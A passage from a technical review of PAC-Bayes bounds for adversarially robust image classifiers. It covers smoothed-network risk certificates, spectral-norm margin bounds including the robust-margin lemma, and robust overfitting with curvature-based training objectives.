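The unit of the radius is also uncertain, because Mustafa and colleagues standardise their images but do not state whether they apply the noise and the perturbations before or after this step. Standardising normally means subtracting the mean of the pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.31 for MNIST when pixels range from 0 to 1. If they apply the noise and the perturbations after standardising, a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to only about 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

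The gap between the training certificate and the bound was about the same for the network with 41 million parameters as for the one with 4.8 million, and Mustafa and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence measures complexity better than the number of parameters does. This conclusion is hard to dispute, since a bound based on parameter count would be vacuous for both networks. But the two experiments also differ in the dataset, the share of data used for the prior and the number of images used to compute the bound, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network size.

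### What happens without a learned prior or a KL penalty

When Mustafa and colleagues replaced the learned prior mean with random weights, the CIFAR-10 posterior did no better than random guessing. On MNIST the posterior still learned, but its certified training error was higher and the gap between that error and the bound was much wider. The KL penalty keeps the posterior close to the prior, which here is centered on a random network, and on CIFAR-10 the posterior apparently could not move far enough away to classify well.

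Setting the KL penalty to zero had the opposite effect, improving the certified training error but making the bounds vacuous. The size of the network explains why. If the posterior's variance for a weight is $\rho$ times the prior's, that weight contributes $\frac12(\rho - 1 - \ln\rho)$ to the KL term. Halving the standard deviation of every weight gives $\rho = 1/4$ and a contribution of 0.32 per weight, which adds up to 13 million over 41 million weights, compared with 15,000 images.

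The same formula implies that a certifiable posterior must stay close to its prior. A KL term of 500 allows a uniform change in the variances of at most 0.7%. If the variances stay fixed, the mean of a typical weight can shift by only half a percent of its standard deviation. A small number of weights can change more, but the posterior as a whole remains nearly identical to the prior. Most of the robustness must therefore come from the first stage of training, which raises the question of whether the method amounts to a data split.

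### The width of the prior and the role of dropout

On CIFAR-10, training the posterior failed when the prior variance was above 0.015, and reducing it below 0.01 did not help. The workshop version lists the values tried, from 0.0025 to 0.06. On MNIST, the chosen value was 0.03.

These numbers are probably standard deviations, although Mustafa and colleagues call them covariances. A variance of 0.015 means a standard deviation of 0.12, while the usual initialisation for a layer with 512 filters gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.02. Noise six times as large as the weights would destroy most of what the network had learned. A standard deviation of 0.015 fits better with Göring and colleagues' finding that noise of 0.01 already lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to 67%.

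The upper limit on the prior's width is expected, because too much weight noise destroys the network. The lack of any effect below 0.01 is more surprising. If the posterior's mean has moved a fixed distance, the KL term is inversely proportional to the variance, so going from 0.01 to 0.0025 should multiply the KL term by at least four. If the bounds hardly changed, the posterior's mean probably hardly moved.

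The results depended heavily on dropout in the first stage. In early experiments without it, the prior often reached a training error close to 0%, but the posterior's error stayed at about 50%. The best dropout rate on CIFAR-10 was about 20%, and higher rates made the bounds worse again. Mustafa and colleagues suspect that the prior overfits without dropout. That would explain the gap, because the two errors are measured on different images and the posterior's 50% would largely be the prior's error on images it had not seen. Another possible explanation is that dropout accustoms the network to internal noise, which helps it tolerate random weights. The experiment does not separate these explanations. In either case, the damage appears in the bound's empirical term and not in its KL term, so a small KL term does not indicate how well the prior generalised.

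### Noise and attacks during training

Adversarial training lowered the certified training error, as Mustafa and colleagues expected, but left the gap between that error and the bound almost unchanged. They had expected the gap to widen because adversarial training makes the task harder. They conclude that KL regularization is compatible with adversarial training when the networks are smoothed. The result is encouraging for certification but is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. A posterior that stays close to its prior will have a small gap under almost any training loss, and the bound excludes the images that the prior may have overfitted.

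On CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger attack radii had better bounds at most radii but worse ones at radii below 0.2. Reducing the input noise from $\sigma = 0.5$ to 0.25 had the reverse effect, as the bounds improved at small radii but collapsed at radii of 0.7 and above.

This collapse comes mostly from the certification procedure, not from generalization. At $r = 0.7$, a certificate requires the correct label to have a probability above 91.9% for $\sigma = 0.5$ and above 99.7% for $\sigma = 0.25$. After allowing for the confidence limit, the correct label must appear in about 93% and 99.9% of the 10,000 draws, respectively. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius that 10,000 draws can certify is 0.80, so the bound is exactly 1 at larger radii. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to recognise, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the radius of interest.

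Adding the noise only after training does not work. When Mustafa and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks without noise and then smoothed them with $\sigma = 0.25$, the networks trained on clean images gave no reasonable certificates. Noise at this level has a typical length of 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, and a network trained without it cannot give the right label often enough.

Such networks might still be robust without smoothing, even if the certificate does not show it. To check this, Mustafa and colleagues attacked the unsmoothed networks with PGD. The unsmoothed networks' error under attack was consistently higher than the certified error of the smoothed networks. Since PGD gives a lower bound on the adversarial error and the certificate gives an upper bound, the smoothed networks were more robust on these images.

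Mustafa and colleagues also conclude that it is difficult to find a posterior under which most unsmoothed networks are robust. This does not follow from the experiment as they describe it, because the attacked networks were deterministic. Their argument about linear classifiers supports it better. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight of a length-1 vector in 784 dimensions increases its typical length to about 3, and the worst-case shift in the score grows by the same factor. It is unclear how far this carries over to deep networks.

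### Later work

As of December 2026, no later work appears to have computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes certificate for the worst-case risk of a deep network, including for other norms or for datasets larger than CIFAR-10. Sabanayagam and colleagues published certificates in 2025 that cover the worst case, but for linear regression.

The amount of computation is one obstacle. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. Using 30% of them for the bound, with the same number of weight and noise draws, would take about 1.2 trillion forward passes through a larger network. A smaller sample would require less computation but increase the complexity term. In the workshop version, Mustafa and colleagues observe that the average error settled quickly as they drew more samples, which suggests that a sharper analysis could require fewer. They also propose extending the method to other norms by smoothing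 with different noise. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations this looks unpromising, given the limits of smoothing in that norm.

Some theoretical work has continued to combine PAC-Bayes with smoothing. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a vote over both random weights and random input noise, and prove a bound that holds under any perturbation within a certified radius. Unlike the certificate for a Gibbs classifier, it applies directly to the vote. But the complexity term in their basic inequality is

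$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

which is much larger than the square-root form of the ordinary bound. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it reaches 1 at a KL term of about 3,100. The final theorem replaces the KL term with norms of the weight matrices and leaves out the constants, so it does not yield a numerical certificate. Its practical use is as a guide to training, where Jin and colleagues penalise large spectral norms to improve robustness. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) also derives a training penalty from a PAC-Bayes analysis of smoothed networks. It aims to improve robustness on the class where the network does worst, by shrinking the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which classes the network confuses.

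Other researchers have obtained guarantees for larger models by either not using PAC-Bayes or not covering worst-case perturbations. *PROSAC* (2024) uses a separate calibration set to test whether a model's adversarial risk is below a chosen level, and limits the probability of wrongly declaring the model safe. The method works with vision transformers and residual networks, but it only tests the risk under particular attacks, such as PGD, so a stronger attack could cause a higher risk.

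*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the full pointwise certificate with an approximate test, to avoid most of the noise draws that smoothing needs. The test is calibrated to keep the rate of false approvals within a chosen limit. A false approval occurs when the test accepts an input whose prediction a perturbation can change. With a limit of 10%, the test accepted slightly more inputs than ordinary smoothing but also made more false approvals. The method has been run on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its guarantee concerns the reliability of the test and does not bound the network's adversarial risk.

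## Norm-based bounds for a single deterministic network

The risk certificates for adversarially trained posteriors apply to a Gibbs classifier, whereas most networks in use have one fixed set of weights. PAC-Bayes can also bound the risk of a single network if the random weights appear only in the proof. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) bounds clean error this way, and later papers extended the argument to adversarial risk. The resulting bounds depend on norms of the weight matrices and hold for all weights at once. They are therefore uniform convergence bounds, which have known limits in deep learning.

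### Weight noise as a proof device

Let $F_w(x)$ be the vector of class scores that a network with weights $w$ gives to an input $x$. Its margin on an example is the lead of the correct class over the best wrong one,

$$M_w(x,y) = F_w(x)_y - \max_{c\neq y}F_w(x)_c.$$

For $\gamma > 0$, the margin error $\hat R^\gamma(w)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. It includes all misclassified examples and the correctly classified ones whose margin does not exceed $\gamma$.

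Now add random noise $u$ to the weights. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. All margins then change by less than $\gamma/2$, and the proof has four steps:

1. Discard the noise draws that change some score by $\gamma/4$ or more, and let $\tilde Q$ be the distribution of the remaining noisy networks.
2. If $w$ misclassifies a new input, its margin there is at most 0, so every network in $\tilde Q$ has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$. The risk of $w$ is therefore at most the expected margin error of $\tilde Q$ at level $\gamma/2$.
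3. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds that expected margin error by the margin error of $\tilde Q$ on the training examples plus a complexity term.
4. If a network in $\tilde Q$ has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, then $w$ has a margin of at most $\gamma$ there. The training term is therefore at most $\hat R^\gamma(w)$.

With $Q$ as the distribution of $w+u$ before any draws are discarded, the result is

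$$R(w) \le \hat R^\gamma(w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Discarding up to half of the draws can double the KL term and add 2 to it, which is part of why the constant is large. Both error terms are now for the fixed network $w$, and the noise affects only the KL term.

### The clean bound and spectral complexity

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur's thesis, divides the remaining work into two steps, first finding the largest noise that the margin allows and then calculating the KL term for that noise.

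Let $W_1,\dots,W_D$ be the weight matrices of a ReLU network with $D$ layers, at most $H$ units per layer, and inputs of length at most $B$. For a matrix $W$, $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm and $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Noise $U_i$ in layer $i$ changes that layer's output by at most $\lVert U_i\rVert_2$ times the length of the layer's input. Each later layer can then stretch the change by its own spectral norm. If no $\lVert U_i\rVert_2$ exceeds $\lVert W_i\rVert_2/D$, the changes from all layers add up to at most

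$$\lVert F_{w+u}(x)-F_w(x)\rVert \le e\,B\,\prod_{i=1}^D\lVert W_i\rVert_2\,\sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert_2}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2}.$$

The factor $e$ appears because the later layers are also noisy. Each can amplify a change by an extra factor of up to $1+1/D$, and $(1+1/D)^D$ is less than $e$.

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the scores unchanged. The proof uses this freedom to give all layers the same spectral norm $\beta$. For independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on every weight, all the $\lVert U_i\rVert_2$ are below $s\sqrt{2H\ln(4DH)}$ with probability at least 1/2. The scores therefore change by less than $\gamma/4$ if

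$$s = \frac{\gamma}{42\,D\,B\,\beta^{D-1}\sqrt{H\ln(4DH)}}.$$

The prior is a Gaussian with the same $s$ centred at zero, so the KL term is $\lVert w\rVert^2/(2s^2)$. Substituting $s$ gives the clean bound of Neyshabur and colleagues,

$$R(w) \le \hat R^\gamma(w) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2D^2H\ln(DH)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

$$\Phi(w) = \prod_{i=1}^D\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2}.$$

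The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but $s$ depends on $\beta$, so the proof uses a grid of priors for different values of $\beta$ and takes a union bound over them.

$\Phi(w)$ is the spectral complexity. The square root of its product term is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Each ratio in the sum ranges from 1, for a matrix that stretches vectors in only one direction, to $H$, for one that stretches all directions equally. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies the margins by 10 and $\Phi$ by 100, so $\Phi/\gamma^2$ stays the same and scaling up the network's scores does not improve the bound.

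*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) had obtained a slightly tighter bound of the same kind without PAC-Bayes, but the PAC-Bayes proof is simpler.

### Sixteen layers with spectral norm 2

For a network of 16 layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, the product in $\Phi$ is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. The sum is at least 16, so $\Phi$ is at least $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion.

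A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 55.4. With $B = 55.4$, 512 units per layer and a generous margin of $\gamma = 10$, the formula permits noise of only $s \approx 10^{-10}$. Mustafa and colleagues used weight noise of roughly 0.01 in their CIFAR-10 certificates, which is about a hundred million times larger. Part of the difference arises because the norm-based proof uses the worst case at every layer, where the change caused by the noise points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

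Training for smaller norms does not solve the problem, because small norms also limit the margins. The scores have a length of at most $B\prod_i\lVert W_i\rVert_2$, so no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times that number. If $\gamma$ is larger still, every training example counts as an error and the bound is trivial. For any smaller $\gamma$, $B^2\Phi/\gamma^2$ is at least $D/2$, and the complexity term is at least

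$$\sqrt{\frac{D^3H\ln(DH)}{2n}}$$

before its constant. With 16 layers, 512 units and 50,000 examples, this is 13.7. The constants in the proof raise it above 600. The bound is therefore vacuous for every network of this shape on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, whatever its weights.

### The worst perturbation moves with the weights

The adversarial loss was easy to use in the PAC-Bayes theorem for a Gibbs classifier because the theorem applies to each weight vector separately. The proof for a single network also compares the scores of $w$ with those of $w+u$. An adversary complicates this comparison because each network has its own worst perturbation, so the two sets of scores are computed on different inputs.

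Suppose that, on a two-class example, perturbation $a$ gives scores of 5 and 4, while perturbation $b$ gives 100 and 98.99. The margins are 1 and 1.01, so $a$ is worse. If weight noise lowers the margin at $b$ by 0.02 and leaves the scores at $a$ unchanged, $b$ becomes the worst perturbation. The scores at the worst perturbation then jump by about 95, although no score at any fixed input changes by more than 0.02.

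*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) dealt with this by analysing specific attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient method, which moves the input a distance $r$ along the gradient of the loss. When that gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction and send the perturbation to the opposite side of the ball. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient has length at least $\mu$ at every input near the data. Under this assumption, if weight noise changes the gradient by a small vector of length $v$, the perturbation moves by at most a small multiple of $rv/\mu$.

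In the notation used here, their bound has $B+r$ in place of $B$ and $(1+C)\,\Phi(w)$ in place of $\Phi(w)$, with

$$C = \frac r\mu\left(\prod_{i=1}^D\lVert W_i\rVert_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^D\prod_{j=1}^i\lVert W_j\rVert_2\right).$$

Without the assumption, $\mu$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes $C$ and the bound arbitrarily large. The assumption is hard to verify, and ordinary training makes it less likely to hold, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network assigns higher probability to the correct label. Even with $\mu = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, $C$ is 4.3 billion in the 16-layer example, which multiplies the complexity term by about 65,000.

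Farnia and colleagues derive similar bounds for PGD and for an attack based on the Wasserstein distance. Each bound has its own constant and covers a single attack.

### The smallest margin is stable

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the gradient assumption. They noticed that the proof can do without the scores at the worst perturbation if it tracks the smallest margin in the ball, which they call the robust margin:

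$$M_{w,r}(x,y) = \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le r}M_w(x+\epsilon,y).$$

In the two-class example, the robust margin falls only from 1 to 0.99 when the worst perturbation switches from $a$ to $b$. By their key lemma, if the margins of two networks $w$ and $w'$ differ by at most $t$ at every point of the ball, the networks' robust margins also differ by at most $t$, even if their worst perturbations differ.

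To prove it, let $\epsilon'$ be the worst perturbation for $w'$. Some other perturbation may be even worse for $w$, so

$$M_{w,r}(x,y) \le M_w(x+\epsilon',y) \le M_{w'}(x+\epsilon',y)+t = M_{w',r}(x,y)+t.$$

Exchanging $w$ and $w'$ gives the inequality in the other direction. The argument compares the two networks only at the same input, so their worst perturbations can be far apart. It minimises a single number, so it applies to margins but not to vectors of scores.

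The rest of the proof is the clean one with robust margins. The effect of weight noise on a margin is proportional to the length of the input, and a perturbed input has a length of at most $B+r$. With $\hat R_r^\gamma(w)$ as the fraction of training examples whose robust margin is at most $\gamma$, every $w$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_r(w) \le \hat R_r^\gamma(w)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+r)^2D^2H\ln(DH)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Dn/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

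This bound covers every attack within the radius and reduces to the clean bound at $r=0$. For the same weights and $\gamma$, the radius hardly changes the complexity term, which increases by 0.9% at $r=0.5$ and $B=55.4$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, Xiao and colleagues measure $B$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and multiply $B+r$ by the square root of the input dimension. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, this gives 57.2 instead of 55.4, an increase of 3%. The increase disappears if the adversary has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, since no valid image has an $\ell_2$ norm above 55.4.

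The lemma does not depend on the shape of the adversary's set. Xiao and colleagues therefore extend the bound to attacks that are not defined by an $\ell_p$ norm, replacing $B+r$ with the largest norm of any input the adversary can produce. For example, shifting an image sideways and filling the gap with black pixels never increases its norm, so the complexity term for an adversary limited to such shifts is the same as without an adversary.

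The empirical term $\hat R_r^\gamma(w)$ is as hard to compute as its counterpart for Gibbs classifiers, and computing it rigorously would again require pointwise certificates, this time for the margin.

### Measured bounds and gaps on VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19, an image network with 19 layers of weights, on three datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They compared the measured generalization gaps with the bounds on those gaps:

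| Dataset | Clean gap | Bound on clean gap | Robust gap | Bound on robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

All six bounds are vacuous, and on CIFAR-10 the robust bound is about 100 billion times the measured gap. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of norm-based bounds is their size, for both clean and adversarial error. Xiao and colleagues give no value for the bound of Farnia and colleagues.

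Xiao and colleagues nevertheless use the comparison to explain why robust gaps are so much larger than clean ones. Earlier robust bounds had extra terms, such as $C$, that might have explained the difference. Since a robust bound can be proved without these terms, Xiao and colleagues attribute the terms to the mathematics of the earlier proofs. They suggest that robust gaps are larger because adversarial training produces networks with a larger spectral complexity, and because margins are smaller at the worst perturbation than on the clean image.

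The table is consistent with this reading but reports only the whole bound, not $\Phi$ and $\gamma$ separately. On CIFAR-10 the bound grows by a factor of 45 from clean to adversarial training. The radius accounts for a few percent at most, so $\Phi/\gamma^2$ must have grown by a factor of roughly 2,000. Over 19 layers, a 22% increase in each spectral norm would be enough to produce this growth. The settings for standard and adversarial training came from two different code repositories, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

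The value of a vacuous bound alone cannot support an explanation of the generalization gap. The clean bound of 1.34 billion is as consistent with a gap of 51% as with the observed 9%. A vacuous bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with the gap. Bartlett and colleagues found such a correlation when they trained AlexNet, an early image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels.

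Among the six cases from Xiao and colleagues, the case with the larger gap also has the larger bound in 13 of the 15 pairs. The two exceptions are adversarial training on MNIST compared with standard training on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 compared with standard training on CIFAR-100. In both, the adversarially trained network has the larger gap but the smaller bound. In the first pair, the gaps are nearly the same, at 9.67% and 9.21%, but the CIFAR-10 bound is about 41,000 times the MNIST bound. Going from standard to adversarial training multiplied the gap by 8.6 and the bound by 2.4 on MNIST, while on CIFAR-100 it multiplied the gap by 3.3 and the bound by 49. Spectral complexity seems to reflect the difficulty of the dataset better than it reflects the extra gap from the adversary.

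Adversarial training is meant to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, yet it apparently increases the product of spectral norms, which is an upper bound on that sensitivity. This can happen because the product is the sensitivity the network would have if its layers were aligned in the worst possible way, and that alignment may not occur anywhere near the data. The product can therefore change without any change in how the network behaves on images.

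Experiments that change the norms directly are better evidence. Farnia and colleagues limited the spectral norm of each layer during adversarial training of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which raised final test accuracy by 9 percentage points for the fast gradient method, 11 for PGD and 4 for the Wasserstein-based method. These gains suggest that controlling spectral norms helps robust generalization, whatever the value of the bound. They do not establish that larger norms cause most of the robust gap, since limiting the norms also changes how training proceeds. The claim that terms like $C$ were artefacts of the earlier proofs has much stronger support, because it rests on a theorem.

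### Residual networks

Several papers have extended the norm-based argument to other architectures or risks, but none reports a computed value for its bound.

Xiao and colleagues extend their own bound to residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Such a layer can stretch a vector by up to $\lVert W_i\rVert_2+1$, and the spectral complexity becomes

$$\prod_{i=1}^D(\lVert W_i\rVert_2+1)^2\sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2}{(\lVert W_i\rVert_2+1)^2}.$$

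This extends the theory to more networks, but it does not tighten the bound for given norms. With 16 layers of spectral norm 2, the product rises from $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) to $3^{32}$ (about 1.9 quadrillion). The product stays small only if the layers' spectral norms are small. For example, it is about 21 when each norm is 0.1.

### Smoothed classifiers

Jin and colleagues adapt the proof to a majority vote over noisy weights and noisy inputs, for two classes. Their weight noise and input noise have the same standard deviation $s$. With probability at least 1/2, every score must stay within $\gamma/8$ of its noiseless value, both when only the weights are noisy and when the inputs are noisy too. They then attach a certified radius to the bound:

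$$r(x) = s\sqrt{-2\ln\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two labels at $x$, the larger first. Large spectral norms force $s$ to be small, so they raise the bound and shrink the radius together. The paper's argument for penalising spectral norms rests on this link.

The guarantee is limited because the radius $r(x)$ differs from input to input and is almost zero where the vote is almost tied. No perturbation shorter than $r(x)$ can change the vote at $x$, so the vote's risk under these perturbations equals its clean risk. To bound the adversarial risk at a fixed radius $r$, one would also have to bound the share of new inputs with $r(x) < r$, which the theorem does not do.

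The radius in the theorem is also extremely small for deep networks. In the 16-layer example with $\gamma=10$, it is about $3\times10^{-11}$ even for an input where 99% of the vote agrees. The experiments use a much larger $s$, which Jin and colleagues choose by measuring how much noise the network can tolerate before it loses about 2% of its accuracy on MNIST, or about 5% on the other datasets. With this choice, their spectral penalty modestly increased the certified radii on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and added at most 3.3% to training time. These results support the penalty as a training method, but they do not evaluate the bound.

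*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* bounds the error of a smoothed network on its worst class. The bound is a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix plus a complexity term that contains $\Phi$. It applies to unperturbed inputs and is finer than the ordinary bound, but not tighter. With $K$ classes and at least $n_{\min}$ training examples in each, the complexity term has $K/(n_{\min}-8K)$ where the ordinary bound has $1/n$. On CIFAR-10, where $K=10$ and $n_{\min}=5{,}000$, the term is about ten times as large, not counting a further constant that depends on $K$.

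### Replacing the width with the number of classes

Two papers from 2026 try to remove the factor $H\ln(DH)$, which comes from adding equal noise to every weight. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, treat the shape of the noise as something to optimise. A sensitivity matrix $A$ describes how strongly each direction in weight space affects the scores, and the method looks for the Gaussian noise with the smallest KL term that still leaves the margins nearly unchanged. After a simplification, the best covariance is proportional to

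$$\left(I+\frac{16\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\right)^{-1},\qquad \kappa\approx4.05,$$

which puts less noise in the directions that matter more. The matrix $A$ comes from the architecture and the norms, not from measured second-order statistics of the weights.

The bound on the clean risk depends on the choice of $A$. If $A$ treats all directions within a layer alike, the factor $H\ln(DH)$ becomes $H^2$, which is worse for any realistic width. The main improvement comes from using a rank-$K$ matrix for each layer. A network with $K$ classes has only $K$ scores, so to a first approximation only $K$ directions in a layer's weight space affect them at any given input. Concentrating on these directions replaces $H\ln(DH)$ with $K$. With 16 layers, 512 units and 10 classes, the factor falls from about 4,600 to 10, which divides the complexity term by 21. A reduction of that size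 would still leave the robust bound for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at about 3 billion.

For convolutional networks, Yi and colleagues also count each filter once instead of once for every position in the image, which can reduce the sum of squared weights considerably. One of their two convolutional bounds relies on swapping the order of a Fourier transform and a ReLU layer, a step that is only approximately valid.

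Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, extend the rank-$K$ method to adversarial risk. Their networks classify whole graphs, such as molecules, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The adversary may add a vector of length at most $r$ to each node's features and rewire the graph in any way. As before, using robust margins replaces $B$ with $B+r$. Rewiring doesn't increase the complexity term, because the matrix that passes information between nodes has a spectral norm of at most 1 for every graph. It can increase the training error, however, because it lets the adversary fool the network more often.

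An earlier robust bound for graph convolutional networks had the same form as Xiao and colleagues' bound, including the factor $H\ln(DH)$. Liang and colleagues replace this factor with $K$. For more general message-passing networks, they also remove a factor that became very large if any single layer had a small spectral norm.

The rank-$K$ step has two weaknesses in both papers. First, it treats the change in the scores as a linear function of the weight noise. Yi and colleagues drop the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion. Liang and colleagues write the linear formula as an exact equation, although the scores of a multi-layer network involve products of weights from different layers.

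The other weakness is that the $K$ relevant directions depend on the input, while the lemma for a single network requires the scores to be stable on all inputs for the same noise. In a linear classifier, where no approximation is needed, weight noise along an input $x$ changes the scores at $x$ but not at an input perpendicular to $x$. So $K$ directions are enough for one input, but the number needed for all inputs is $K$ times the input dimension. An adversary makes this harder, because every perturbed input has its own relevant directions. A proof that handled inputs one at a time might still give a factor close to $K$, but the proof as written does not seem to fully establish the improvement over $H\ln(DH)$.

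## Loss curvature, robust overfitting and PAC-Bayes training objectives

Norm-based bounds use a worst-case estimate of how weight noise passes from layer to layer. An alternative is to measure how quickly the adversarial loss rises around the trained weights. Where the loss is flat, the posterior can be wide, which keeps its KL term small, without raising the training error much. This idea has mainly led to training methods rather than certificates. Much of the interest in it comes from a failure of adversarial training called robust overfitting.

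### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training of image networks, extra epochs rarely do much harm. Adversarial training behaves differently, according to Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the test error under PGD reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4%, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

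| Dataset | Perturbation | Lowest test error under PGD | Final test error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly too low because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best epoch. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the rise in test error, and their lowest errors were higher. Weight penalties and data augmentation did no better than early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. Only training with extra unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and only sometimes.

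Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published 43.4% error of TRADES, a popular variant that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. That error had looked like a clear advance before this comparison. A fair test of a new method therefore needs an early-stopped baseline.

The robust generalization gap at the end of training is very large. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured 84% accuracy under PGD on the training images but 43% on the test images, a gap of 41 percentage points. The gap in ordinary training stayed below 10. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, report a much smaller robust gap for the same architecture. Plain adversarial training gave 62.3% on training images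 and 52.8% on test images, a gap of 9.6 points, and their own method reduced it to as little as 5.1. The training accuracy suggests that they used an early-stopped network. If so, about two thirds of the drop from 41 to 9.6 points comes from fitting the training images less closely, and one third from better test accuracy.

### Adding curvature to the bound

The curvature argument needs derivatives, so it replaces the 0-1 loss with a smooth one, usually cross-entropy. Let $\hat L_r(w)$ be the average training loss at the worst perturbations and $L_r(w)$ its expected value on new examples. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean $w$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so a draw from it is $w+u$ with zero-mean noise $u$. If $\mathbf H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\hat L_r$ at $w$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

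$$\hat L_r(w+u) \approx \hat L_r(w) + u^\top\nabla\hat L_r(w) + \tfrac12\, u^\top\mathbf H u.$$

The linear term averages to zero. The quadratic term averages to $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf H\Sigma)$, half the sum of curvature times variance over the eigenvectors of $\mathbf H$. For a loss between 0 and $C$, the bound that Xu and Zhang prove for any bounded adversarial loss then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_u[L_r(w+u)] \lesssim \hat L_r(w) + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf H\Sigma) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}.$$

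Wide noise raises the trace term, and narrow noise raises the KL term. Suppose the prior has variance $s_P^2$ in every direction. In a direction with curvature $h_i$, the posterior variance that minimises the sum is

$$s_i^2 = \frac{s_P^2}{1+\lambda s_P^2 h_i},$$

so the best posterior is narrow in sharp directions and almost as wide as the prior in flat ones. With these variances, the curvature adds $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i\ln(1+\lambda s_P^2h_i)$ to the bound.

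Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, simplify this further by replacing $\ln(1+x)$ with $x$. With a prior centred at zero, the quantity to minimise is

$$\hat L_r(w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\lambda s_P^2} + \frac{s_P^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf H).$$

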